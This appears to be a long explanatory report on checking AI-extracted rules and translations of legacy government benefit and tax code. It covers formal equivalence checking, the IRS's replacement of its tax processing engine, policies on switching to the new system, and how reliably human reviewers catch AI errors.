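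The researchers' new compiler, Mlang, passed all of the authority's test cases that they could use, but they did not prove that it agrees with the old system. They used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, only to show that any well-formed program in a core version of M ends in a value or an error. This means their description of the language has no gaps. Another study of the same tax program, *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts*, produced a prototype that translates the tax calculation into formulas for Z3. An equivalence check would also need this translation.

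Catala (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) is a language for writing law as code, working from the statute instead of the old program. A lawyer and a programmer can put the code for each article directly below its text. As in a statute, a general rule can have exceptions that appear much later. If two exceptions apply to the same person and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of choosing one.

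The team coded the rules for French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Their test cases gave the same results as the government's online simulator. The tests did not reveal that the simulator ignored an exemption from the income cap for single-child families in overseas territories. The team found this error only when they read the simulator's source code, and the simulator's developers then fixed it.

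Merigoux and colleagues also wrote a machine-checked proof that one step of the Catala compiler preserves a program's meaning. The step takes up about 100 lines in the compiler, and the proof took about 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work. The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language. The compiler runs a separate version of the code, which the team compared with the proved version by eye.

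Goutagny and colleagues built a concolic testing tool, CUTECat, for Catala. They ran it on the Catala program for French housing benefits, which is 19,655 lines long including the legal text. It generated 186,390 test cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes. The solver took about six minutes of that, and running the program took most of the rest. The tool found one conflict in the rules, which affects people who share a rented bedroom. Merigoux had already found it by hand, but the authorities considered the case unlikely and never said which rule should apply. The work on CUTECat also exposed a rounding error in the Python code that Catala generates.

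To measure what the tool can catch, the researchers planted errors in 20 copies of the program. The tool found all 20, in about half a second on average. This is much better than American Express's result with its planted errors, but the task was easier because each error left some households with no applicable rule or with two conflicting ones, which makes a Catala program stop. A wrong amount would not stop the program, so somebody would have to compare the 186,390 results with the law or with an older system to find one.

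The older system, the French family benefits agency's software for benefits, has 6.9 million lines of COBOL, according to Merigoux's *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (2022). Writing the housing benefits in Catala took one and a half to two months of one person's time. It also revealed a mistake in the government's order, which gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the project had completed proofs of concept with the benefits agency and the tax authority.

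None of these French projects used AI to extract the rules.

### Proving that translated COBOL matches the original

Blain's tool, Ironproof, applies equivalence checking to COBOL directly. An ordinary program, not an AI model, translates the COBOL into Python, and Z3 then looks for a difference. Blain has a financial interest in the tool but is unusually open about its failures.

| Programs | Number |
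|---|---|
| In the test collection | 2,345 |
| With at least one result that the tool could turn into a formula | 782 |
| Proved equivalent | 606 |
| Proved equivalent, with a proved result that depends on a variable input | 14 |

The last row matters most for benefits software. Of the 606 proved programs, 540 take no input and can run in only one way, so running both versions once would have shown that they agree. Another 37 read input, but the formulas leave it out, so each proof covers only one of many possible runs. The programs are also small, with a median of 18 lines across the collection, and Blain wrote or generated many of them. The tool proved 92.3 percent of Blain's own checkable programs and 52.6 percent of other people's.

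Blain tried the tool on business software, using 75 programs from two public sample applications, Amazon's CardDemo and IBM's GenApp. It could not completely translate any of the programs into formulas. It translated only one of their 712 paragraphs, and that paragraph contained a single statement. The main obstacles were database calls, online transactions, text fields and GO TO statements, which are all very common in government systems.

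In April 2026, Blain also used the solver to check translations by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model had translated 586 programs for which Ironproof had already proved its own translation.

| Who wrote the COBOL | Programs | Proved equivalent | Solver found a difference | Could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blain (written or generated), plus a few others | 492 | 480 | 8 | 4 |
| Other people | 94 | 40 | 30 | 24 |

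<br>

Of the 38 differences, 21 involved wrong starting values or off-by-one counters, 10 involved conditions, and 7 arithmetic. The gap between the two rows is a reason to be cautious about tests on code written by a tool's developer.

AI models could take on more of this work. When the solver finds a difference, Ironproof can send it to a language model for a corrected translation, though Blain reports no results for this. *SEDCoT* describes a similar process that uses failing tests, which are first shrunk to make the error easier to see. Blain also suggests, but has not yet built, a way for a model to propose loop invariants for Z3 to check. This would suit AI well because a wrong invariant would fail the check and could not lead to a false proof.

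### When the formulas don't match the machine

A proof applies to the real program only if the formulas describe that program correctly. In August 2026 Blain checked this for an earlier version of Ironproof by running third-party COBOL programs that the tool had proved equivalent to its Python. Only 49 of the 113 programs could run from start to finish, and these were the simplest ones. In 24 of the 49, the COBOL and the Python ended with different values for at least one variable that the proof covered. Blain has not repeated the check on the current version.

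The main cause was the size of COBOL's fields. If a program stores 105 in a two-digit field, COBOL keeps only 05. Numbers in Ironproof's formulas have no size limit, so both sides keep 105 and the solver finds no difference. The missing minus sign in the invented benefits program could go undetected in the same way. Both formulas would give −150, while the real program pays 150.

The formulas can also be wrong about the new program. In 13 of the 49 cases, the formulas agreed with the COBOL run but the Python file did not, because its main section called an empty function. Ironproof also reads the COBOL with a single parser, so any statement the parser misreads will be wrong on both sides of the comparison.

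Ironproof saves its formulas in a standard format, so an agency can confirm each proof with another solver. That guards against a faulty solver, but it won't catch errors in the formulas, because both solvers use the same ones. To check the formulas, the agency has to run the old program and compare its results with what the formulas predict. It should do this on its own mainframe if it can, since Blain, like American Express, used GnuCOBOL, which can behave differently from the mainframe's compiler.

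Even with perfect formulas, a proof doesn't show that the rules follow the law. For the invented benefits program, a solver would reject any rules that correct the missing minus sign.

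## When old and new results differ, which is right, and when is it safe to switch?

Because of its missing minus sign, the invented benefits program pays 150 to a claimant whose other pension is larger than the benefit. If an analyst has edited the extracted rules so that this claimant gets nothing, a test or a solver will detect the difference, but it can't determine which amount the agency should pay. That depends on whether the agency goes by what the old program does, what the law requires, or what its staff do in practice.

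### Code, law and practice

An agency can run the old program to see what it does. Working out what the law requires takes interpretation, and the text may leave a detail open or contain a mistake, as the French order on housing benefits did. Staff practice is the hardest to establish, because people seldom write down how they work around a fault.

Suppose clerks at the benefits agency noticed that some of these payments made no sense, and now cancel them by hand. The program still calculates 150, but the claimant is legally owed nothing and receives nothing. A new system with faithful rules would also calculate 150, which does no harm while the clerks keep cancelling. But if the agency moves the clerks to other work because the new system is meant to run without them, the wrong payments will start going out, even though the new system calculates the same amounts as the old one.

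Workarounds also get into test data. A tester who uses past claims may find a recorded payment of 0 where the program produced 150, and conclude that a faithful rule is wrong. It is safer to compare the rules with the program's output, and to look separately for claims where the final payment differs from that output because somebody overruled the program. If the same correction turns up hundreds of times, the agency probably has a rule that is in neither the code nor the manual. The clerks may also be wrong, for instance if they cancel payments to survivors, who are entitled to them.

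Leaving practice aside, an extracted rule may or may not match the code, which itself may or may not match the law. The examples below assume that the law caps the benefit at 800, subtracts other pensions except for survivors, and reduces the benefit to zero if the other pension is larger than the benefit.

| | Old program follows the law | Old program departs from the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Extracted rule matches the program** | Both cap the benefit at 800 | Both pay 150 to the claimant whose other pension is larger than the benefit |
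| **Extracted rule differs from the program** | The rule lacks the survivors' exception and pays a survivor 650 instead of 800 | The rule pays nothing where the program pays 150 |

Differential testing reports only the cases in the bottom row. For case x, L(x) is the lawful result, P(x) is the old program's result, and R(x) is the extracted rules' result. If the old program is wrong and the extracted rules copy its error, then R(x) = P(x) ≠ L(x). The test compares only R with P, so it finds no difference. Running more test cases or proving that R and P agree would not reveal the error either.

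In the bottom row, where the two results differ, at least one is unlawful, but the difference doesn't show which. In the bottom right cell, the old result is wrong and the new one is right. If a team has been told to remove every difference, a programmer will "repair" the new rule by putting the old fault back.

Written requirements can be wrong, just as old code can. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, describes a case in *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). The IRS built incorrect business requirements into an interface that shares tax data with the Department of Education, and it sent the department incorrect information. Testing the interface against those requirements could not have revealed the mistake.

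### Copy the old faults or correct them?

Some agencies reproduce the old behavior first and correct it later as a separate change. The IRS took this approach when it rebuilt the core of its individual tax system. It aimed to keep "all current functionality and capabilities", according to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024). The best reason to do this is that every difference then counts as an error in the new system until someone shows otherwise, so testers can find defects without knowing the law.

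The main drawback of postponing corrections is that the agency knowingly keeps making wrong decisions about people, and may never make the corrections. Once a new system is running, fixing its known faults competes with all other work for money and staff. SSA put other projects ahead of its plan to replace its core systems, and an agency could easily do the same with a list of postponed corrections.

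Correcting errors during the rebuild gets people the right amounts sooner and saves programmers from reproducing behavior the agency wants to remove. SSA evidently intends to do this at least in part, since it is saving some audit fixes for its modernized systems. But the corrections also create many more differences between old and new results, which can hide errors in the extracted rules. Suppose the agency tests a million claims, and correcting the missing minus sign changes 20,000 of them. If the extracted rules also omit the survivors' exception, changing another 300, the test shows 20,300 differences. Testers who expected about 20,000 may not look further. If the new system had copied the missing minus sign, the test would have shown only the 300 differences caused by the omitted exception.

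Testers can recover most of that clarity by predicting the effect of each correction. For the missing minus sign, the expected result is

E(x) = 0 if the claimant is not a survivor and the other pension exceeds the capped benefit, and E(x) = P(x) otherwise.

They then compare R with E instead of P. The 20,000 intended differences disappear and the 300 errors remain. But the prediction is also a rule, so it can be missing a condition too. Without "is not a survivor", E would predict no payment for survivors with large other pensions. The faulty rules also pay these survivors nothing, so the test would pass. With ten corrections that affect one another, E becomes a program that itself needs testing.

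Building each correction with a switch is usually better. Programmers write both the old behavior and the lawful one, testers compare the old and new systems with the correction off, and the agency turns it on at a date set in advance. This takes extra programming, but it keeps the old program usable as an oracle without leaving the fault in place indefinitely. For a small fault, the agency could correct the old program first, so that both systems change together. However, this means more work on code the agency is about to retire, and it may have nobody left who can do that work safely.

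### Deriving the rules a second time from policy

None of these options helps with a fault the agency doesn't know about. To find one, the agency needs a second set of rules. A team or a model reads the statute, the regulations and the manuals without seeing the code, and writes the rules in the same form as the extracted ones. Someone then matches the two lists and runs the same cases through both.

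A rule that appears only on the list from the code may be a programmer's unrecorded decision, such as where to round. It may also be dead code, or the model may have made it up. If a rule appears only on the list from policy, the extraction may have missed it, it may be a law that nobody programmed, or it may be a step that staff carry out by hand.

When the two lists have a matching rule, test cases can show whether it gives the same results. These are four possible outcomes for the invented program:

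| Old program | Rules from code | Rules from policy | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 0 | The extracted rules copy a fault in the old program |
| 800 | 650 | 800 | The extraction dropped the survivors' exception |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | An analyst corrected the fault during extraction |
| 800 | 800 | 650 | The policy team overlooked the survivors' exception |

In the first and last rows, the code and the extracted rules agree with each other but not with policy. To tell whether the old program or the policy team is wrong, someone has to go back to the law.

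The method works best on details that policy documents state explicitly. In the Medicare test, it would probably have caught the wrong limits on patients' payments, because Medicare publishes the real ones, but probably not the missing condition "units greater than 0", because few manuals discuss claims for zero units of care.

AI could make this second reading much cheaper, but it makes some of the same mistakes with policy as with code. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published by Digital Government Hub in March 2025, reports four experiments by Georgetown University researchers on the rules for SNAP, which helps people with low incomes buy food, and Medicaid, which gives them health insurance. The researchers tested GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Gemini (1.5 Flash). These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current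 model would achieve, but the kinds of error are more likely to carry over.

In the first experiment, the models answered questions about eligibility without receiving any documents. People scored the answers from 1 to 5, and each model's average for completeness was between 2.8 and 3.0. Average completeness was 3.1 for questions about a single criterion, such as income, but 2.0 for questions about who qualifies overall.

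The second experiment gave GPT-4o the official manuals of six states for each program, the longest 1,395 pages. The model couldn't read that much at once, so a search tool picked out passages for each question. Across 228 answers, average accuracy was above 4 for every state and program, but average completeness was never above 3.2, and for SNAP in Georgia it was 1.74. One answer listed being 53 to 59 years old as a criterion for SNAP in Georgia, apparently because the search had found a passage about work requirements. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies, and some prompts limited the answer to 500 words, which must have lowered completeness. Still, the pattern resembles rule extraction from code, where most of what a model writes is correct and the larger problem is what it leaves out.

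The third experiment had the best results. The researchers wrote a template listing the SNAP rules they wanted, and GPT-4o filled in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right. With passages from the manuals, it got all but a few items right. One of the errors was how long approval lasts in Georgia. The document collection lacked the passage on that rule, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the value blank.

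The template made the task easier because the model didn't have to discover which rules exist. If an agency used its extracted rules as the template and had a model look up each one in the manuals, the check would confirm amounts and dates but wouldn't find any rule the extraction had missed.

In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide who has to register for work under Georgia's SNAP rules. A short prompt produced unusable code, and a detailed one produced partly correct code. The researchers also had the model work in stages, first summarizing the policy, then outlining the program, then writing it. Errors accumulated from stage to stage and the final program did not run, although the researchers had expected this approach to help.

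Two of those errors were dropped conditions. The summary stated that people aged 51 to 59 must register but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline exempted everyone who cares for another person, without checking that the person receiving care was a young child or incapacitated. The first error would make too many people register, and the second too few. The experiment covered only one set of rules in one state, and the researchers judged the code themselves because they had no test cases from policy experts.

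An agency can therefore use AI for the policy list, but it shouldn't treat that list as the correct answer. The list is useful because it comes from a different source than the code. A model that misses a condition in a long manual may well find it in the COBOL, where it is an ordinary IF statement. Using another model, or people, for the second list makes shared mistakes less likely. The Georgetown researchers suggest comparing results from policy with existing eligibility systems. Agencies would have to do this themselves, because Digital Government Hub reports that none in the US publishes its eligibility code.

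### How the IRS replaced its tax engine

The IRS has kept individual taxpayers' accounts in a system called the Individual Master File since the 1960s. In 2016 it began converting two of the system's most complex programs from assembly language to Java. Programmers translated the code, rather than AI extracting rules from it, but the agency still had to decide what to do when old and new results differed and when the new code was good enough, as it would with extracted rules.

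According to an IRS privacy assessment, the two programs post transactions to accounts, settle the accounts, and then determine whether to issue refunds and notices. The old versions could handle only one tax module (one taxpayer's record for one tax and period) at a time. The Java version can keep more than one in memory, so its structure is different and testers had to judge it by its output.

TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project’s Estimation Methodology Aligns with Best Practices* (2022) gives the size of the job as 214,000 lines of code. In early 2020, tests of individual pieces of the new code covered about 45 percent of it, compared with an industry standard of 80 percent, and used data that developers had made up. An outside contractor warned that errors missed at this stage would cause delays during the final comparison with the old system. The project reached 80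 percent in May 2021. It also asked to test with real taxpayer data but did not get permission because the test software lacked sufficient controls.

The contractor was also concerned that rules embedded in complex Java code would be nearly as cumbersome to interpret and trace as they were in the old system. In 2022 the IRS was still documenting the rules. An agency can therefore finish translating its code and still have no readable statement of its rules.

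For the comparison, the IRS invented what it called high-volume functional testing. It ran large amounts of data through both versions and compared the output files. According to TIGTA's 2024 audit, it put the differences into three classes:

- **Defects in the new code** were errors in the Java programs.
- **Issues in the old system** were faults in its logic or data that the comparison had exposed. Some were only inconsistent formats, which prevented a match but did no harm in daily use.
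- **Acceptable differences** were those that the IRS had decided not to act on. Testers still had to check the systems that receive the output, and any harm there disqualified the difference from this class.

The scheme is sensible, and the check on receiving systems is a good safeguard. But all three classes cover only differences between the old and new results, so if the Java programs had copied an unlawful calculation exactly, it would not have appeared in any of them.

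In the next stage, a parallel run, both versions would process the same live work from April to December 2024. The new engine was to take over in January 2025. Before the parallel run could begin, the new engine had to complete 38 cycles without a defect. A cycle is a period of processing, such as a week. The IRS had selected cycles with different kinds of work, including refunds, peak season and the end of the year.

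In August 2023 the project team formally recorded a risk that it would not be ready in time. By September it knew it would miss the requirement. On November 16 the chief information officer verbally approved a different approach: test all the selected cycles, fix as many defects as possible, and start in April anyway. On December 18 the IRS marked the risk as closed because it had put a plan in place to address it.

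A briefing on the day of the approval listed seven risks in the plan. The new engine would not run on live work during peak filing season until after the switch. Testers would not finish checking the end-of-year cycles before the switch either, so some fixes might have to wait until mid-2025. Programmers would be repairing defects from earlier tests and from the parallel run at the same time, and serious defects could leave no stable period before January. These risks made it more important for the IRS to be able to return to the old system, which it would have to maintain alongside the new one.

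Staff told the auditors that these seven items were not official risks. As a result, they did not appear in the quarterly reports that inform Congress and the GAO. TIGTA concluded that the IRS should have kept the original risk open and marked it as under mitigation, and the IRS agreed to report updated risks. The auditors also found that the project team had monitored its defects effectively, which is how it noticed the problem in August 2023. The failure came later, when managers replaced a measurable requirement with "as many defects as possible", which any result would meet.

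The January switch did not happen. In September 2024 the head of the IRS, Danny Werfel, said the agency would keep the old engine for another filing season "out of an abundance of caution". According to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024), the missing peak season was one of the IRS's reasons, and a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. That is at most about 43 cents for each of the roughly 163 million taxpayers whose accounts the IRS processes, which seems a reasonable price for not trying out a new engine on everyone's refunds in the busiest months.

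According to Government Executive's *Job cuts could throw a wrench in the IRS's plan to modernize* (2025), two employees said in June 2025 that the engine would go live the following month, and one warned that it could be hard to maintain because a contract with a central vendor was ending. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* confirms that the engine went into production and that its two main jobs have run consistently since mid-2025. Switching in summer gave the agency about half a year of live operation before the next peak. The postponement also gave it the chance to run both engines through the 2025 peak, but the plan does not say whether it did and gives no figures on differences or wrong results.

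The 2026 filing season was the first in which the IRS relied on the new engine. The IRS processed about 98 percent of 177 million individual and business returns, much as in the previous year, according to a GAO report covered by MeriTalk (2026). The delays that MeriTalk describes arose in systems for converting paper returns. *IRS had successful filing season despite challenges* (Cohn, 2026) also mentions that millions of taxpayers waited a long time for refunds, but doesn't connect the waits to the engine. This is some evidence against a major breakdown, but not evidence that the amounts were right, because a return with a wrong refund also counts as processed.

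The IRS is now building on the engine. It has moved several more jobs from the old system to Java, used AI tools to improve some of that code, and plans to extract more logic from the remaining old jobs. TIGTA reported in 2025 that a separate project will use the engine to process accounts in real time instead of in batches. Any fault in the engine would spread to these later systems, and the old programs will become less useful for finding it as the new systems' design diverges from theirs.

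### What a switching rule needs

The requirement of 38 clean cycles was a good start because anyone could check whether the engine had met it, but there was no agreed consequence for failure. A switching rule should state that a missed threshold postpones the switch, and that anyone who waives the threshold must explain why in writing and inform the outside bodies that oversee the project. The agency has to settle this early, because remaining defects start to look minor once a launch date is close.

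It should also be clear how much a threshold proves. If the 38 cycles were a random sample of weeks, a clean result would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with defects in up to

1 − 0.05^(1/38) ≈ 0.08

of all weeks, or about four weeks a year. Choosing cycles with different kinds of work, as the IRS did, is better than choosing them at random. But the threshold should also cover individual cases, and it should count people as well as money. A one-cent difference on a million payments costs $10,000 in total and hurts almost nobody, while a single dropped condition can cost one person a whole pension.

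Even a small difference between old and new results should be accepted only if someone can explain it. The extracted hospice rule, for example, pays $142.91 for zero units of care. If three such claims turned up in a month, a tester might assume the data was bad and accept the difference, and the new system would still lack the condition missing from the rule. Each accepted difference should therefore come with an explanation of its cause, the exact conditions under which it occurs, and a date for reviewing it.

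Before the parallel run starts, the agency should name the person who will decide which result is right. Programmers can establish that the old program pays 150 and the new one pays nothing, but whether the claimant is entitled to the money is a legal question. The decision therefore belongs with an official who is responsible for the benefit and can ask lawyers and front-line staff. This official should not also be responsible for the launch date. For each type of difference, the record should show both results, the lawful result, the decision and the reason. Otherwise the next team will find the same difference and may decide it the other way.

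The parallel run must cover a full year of the agency's work, or at least every part of the year in which the program does something different. For a tax agency, that includes January to mid-April, which the IRS's original schedule left out entirely. For a pension agency, it includes the annual increase and the recomputation of old claims. Replaying last year's data can cover the calculations for a missing season, and the IRS did include peak periods in its high-volume tests. But a replay shows less about how the new system handles live data, late corrections and other systems under strain. Speed also matters. In October 2023 the new engine took 4.6 hours for a job with a three-hour limit, and it met the limit only after the IRS doubled the number of computing partitions.

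During a parallel run, the agency must also decide whether the new system keeps its own stored records or has them reset from the old system's each night. If each system keeps its own, one early error can produce a new difference in every later cycle, and testers may be overwhelmed by repeats. Nightly resets make differences easier to trace because none are carried over from earlier errors, but they also hide errors that build up over months. It makes sense to reset the records at first, then let the new system run on its own records for the last few months before the switch.

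The old system also has to remain usable after the switch, at least until the new one has been through its first full season. This is expensive, because programmers must implement every change in the law twice and operators must keep both systems running. The old system also needs to be able to read records that the new one has written, and the agency should test switching back before it depends on it. Switching back doesn't undo payments already made, so the agency needs a record of every case the new system decided, with the inputs it used, to recompute those cases and pay people what they are owed.

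## How much can human reviewers check?

Most of the checks described so far create work for people, who have to decide whether an unmatched branch of code is housekeeping or a missing rule and explain each difference between old and new results. An agency may also want a person to read every extracted rule before programmers build from it. MITRE's researchers recommend close supervision for mission-critical work.

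### Estimating the load

Swimm's audit of the hospice pricer covered 280 rules from 4,692 lines of code, about one rule for every 17 lines. At that density, a million lines hold about 60,000 rules. If a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each, reading them all takes about 10,000 hours:

hours = (lines of code ÷ lines per rule) × minutes per rule ÷ 60.

Few people can read this kind of material carefully for eight hours a day. At four careful hours a day, 220 days a year, one reviewer would need more than 11 years to review a million lines, and a team of five would need a little over two. The same team would need about 136 years for SSA's 60 million lines.

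Only the 280 rules and the 4,692 lines are measurements. The 10 minutes and the four hours are assumptions, and one program's density may not hold for a whole system. For a million lines, the total changes like this:

| Lines of code per rule | 2 minutes per rule | 10 minutes per rule | 30 minutes per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
| 50 | 700 hours | 3,300 hours | 10,000 hours |
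| 100 | 300 hours | 1,700 hours | 5,000 hours |

A pricer does little except calculate payments, so a system that also prints letters and moves files probably has fewer rules per line. But the agent skipped some of the hospice pricer's paragraphs, so that program must contain more rules than the agent extracted. The longest list for the outpatient pricer had only 226 rules, or one for every 83 lines, mainly because the agent missed so much. An agency that budgets review time by the number of extracted rules will therefore set aside the least time for the extractions that missed the most.

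Corrections take time too. The audit found faults in 38 of the 280 rules. At that rate, 60,000 rules would include about 8,000 faulty ones, and fixing them at an hour each would take almost as long as the reading. Newer models probably make fewer errors, which reduces the time spent on corrections but not on reading.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Ten minutes is plenty for reading a sentence, but may be too little for checking it against a program. How much a reviewer can catch depends on what else is on the desk. This table takes three errors from the Medicare test:

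| The reviewer has | No rules from the main payment paragraph | "Units greater than 0" is missing | $1,300 instead of $1,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible, unless the reviewer remembers the amount |
| The rule and the lines it came from | Invisible, since no rule leads to those lines | Visible | Visible |
| The rule and the statute or manual | Visible if the manual describes the calculation | Probably invisible | Visible if the manual gives the amount |
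| The rule and test results | Visible if a test claim reaches the paragraph | Visible if a test claim has zero units | Visible if a test claim reaches the limit |

A reviewer who has only the text of the extracted rules can correct little besides the wording. A reviewer who also has the code can find two of the three errors within minutes, but not the missing rules. As Rosenbaum writes, "You cannot audit what you don't know is missing." The parser's list of code that has no matching rule lets the reviewer find these omissions.

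A link from a rule to its source code helps reviewers only if the code is easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations of an AI's answer often made people rely on it too much. Explanations helped when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task unaided. Reviewers can probably check the five lines of the hospice rule that easily, but probably not a 400-line paragraph of code.

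### How well people check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. A reviewer may approve a wrong rule because the AI wrote it, or fail to look for a rule because the AI left it out. None of the experiments below had people check rules extracted from old code, but some of the results probably apply to rules because the reviewers in those experiments faced a similar problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects for future studies.

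The experiment closest to rule review is in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), where 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it failed visibly, and in some it had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A believable wrong rule also gives no sign of failure, so this result should carry over to rule review. Rule reviewers may do even worse, because they can't test a rule written in prose by running it.

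A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of a web-browsing agent. The final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The paper gives the design's effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With so few people, these figures are rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a tidy account of how a model derived a rule could reassure a reviewer more than it helps them check the rule.

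Links to the source carry a similar risk. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The AI's help corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The researchers then looked at the 48 cases in which the physician had been right and the AI wrong:

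| Did the physician think a citation supported the AI's wrong answer? | Cases | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| Yes | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the second group may have had harder questions. But the hospice rule presents a very similar situation. A link from that rule would take a reviewer to the right five lines. The reviewer would see the code 0652, the number 32 and the payment formula, and could easily conclude that the lines support the rule. It would be safer to ask reviewers to count the conditions in the source code and in the rule, and to compare them one by one.

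Experts also accept wrong advice, though not often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in tissue samples was above 25 percent. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7 percent, they replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but their estimates were further off when they were rushed. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted them.

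An agency might hope that reviewers will be more careful if it labels the rules as AI-generated. Two experiments suggest that a label changes behavior without necessarily improving the check:

- Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reading code that people had written. When a label attributed a piece of code to an AI, they looked at it for up to 60 percent longer but did not read it more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many faults they found.
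- Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two security fixes. An AI had written both, but the researchers then said that a person had written one of them. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, while most ignored the information.

These participants were not simply too trusting. A reviewer can distrust AI and still miss its errors, and rejecting good rules just because an AI produced them also wastes time.

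Having a second AI comment on the rules may not save reviewers time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a controlled study where AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. In rule review, the equivalent would be a list of unclear phrases that distracts reviewers from a missing condition.

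The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work. If a reviewer can approve a rule with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the agency should expect more wrong rules to be approved.

Heavy workloads make these problems worse. The best evidence on workload comes from a field study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews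 with comments per month as before, but approved about twice as many changes without commenting.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is some evidence that lighter review did no immediate harm. But developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, and a wrong eligibility rule may go unnoticed for years. An agency with a deadline and 60,000 rules should expect the same drift toward silent approval, and should track how many rules each reviewer approves per hour.

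### Who is left to do the reviewing

The ideal reviewer can read COBOL or assembly and also knows the benefit or tax that the software calculates. If nobody knows both, a programmer and a benefit or tax specialist can review each rule together. A 10-minute review then takes 20 minutes of staff time, and reviewing the million lines takes 20,000 staff hours.

The IRS has been losing both kinds of people. Its IT staff fell 31 percent between January and December 2025, from 8,647 to 5,954, according to the *Annual Report to Congress 2025* by the National Taxpayer Advocate, who leads an independent office within the agency. TIGTA's *Status of the IRS's Workforce as of January 2026* (2026) gives a slightly different count of 2,497 departures from IT, or 29 percent. The IRS also reassigned 1,143 IT employees to its chief operating officer, which brings the reduction to 42 percent.

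Neither count shows how many of these people could read the old code, but the IRS lost a disproportionate share of its experienced staff. Forty percent of employees aged 55 or older left, compared with 30 percent of the whole workforce. About a third of revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, also left, as did about a third of tax examiners, who review returns. People in these jobs are among those who might notice that a rule contradicts practice. The IRS then assigned 1,173 employees from other units to help serve taxpayers in the 2026 filing season, and more than half of them were in grades that include senior and highly specialized staff.

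FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* reports that the head of the IRS told senators the staff cuts had not harmed operations, which Senate Democrats strongly disputed. Even if the claim is right, the remaining staff could run the systems through a smooth filing season and still not have thousands of hours to spare for checking rules.

The agency is also short of people who understand AI. In March 2026, GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* reported that a team working on trial projects such as code generation tools had lost half its staff by May 2025, and that support for 10 of its 11 projects had paused or stopped. The team that oversees the IRS's use of AI had lost more than three quarters of its staff, including contractors. The IRS had not identified the AI skills it needs or planned how to close the gaps,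 but it agreed to do both. It also plans to hire 175 IT employees, about 7 percent of the number who left, Government Executive reported in April. These new employees won't know the old code.

### Which rules to read first

An agency with too few reviewers has to choose. A simple ranking multiplies the chance q that a rule is wrong by the number n of people it affects in a year and the average loss a to each:

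expected harm = q × n × a.

Disagreement between models can help to estimate q. The other two factors can point in different directions, as these invented figures show:

| If this rule is wrong | People affected | Loss per person per year | Total loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the cent | 1,000,000 | $0.06 | $60,000 |
| Survivors' exception | 300 | $1,800 | $540,000 |
| Eligibility of a small group | 20 | $9,600 | $192,000 |

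Ranking rules by the number of people affected puts the rounding rule first, although nobody would notice the loss. Ranking them by total money puts the rule for survivors first, but the 20 people in the last row each lose their whole benefit. An agency could reasonably require review of every rule that can end a benefit, however few people it affects, and rank the rest by total money.

Testers can find out how many people a rule affects by running a year of claims through the old program and counting how often each branch runs. They should rank the branches by this count, rather than ranking the extracted rules, so that branches the AI left out are ranked too. Branches that no claim reached also need some attention, since next year's rates may trigger them.

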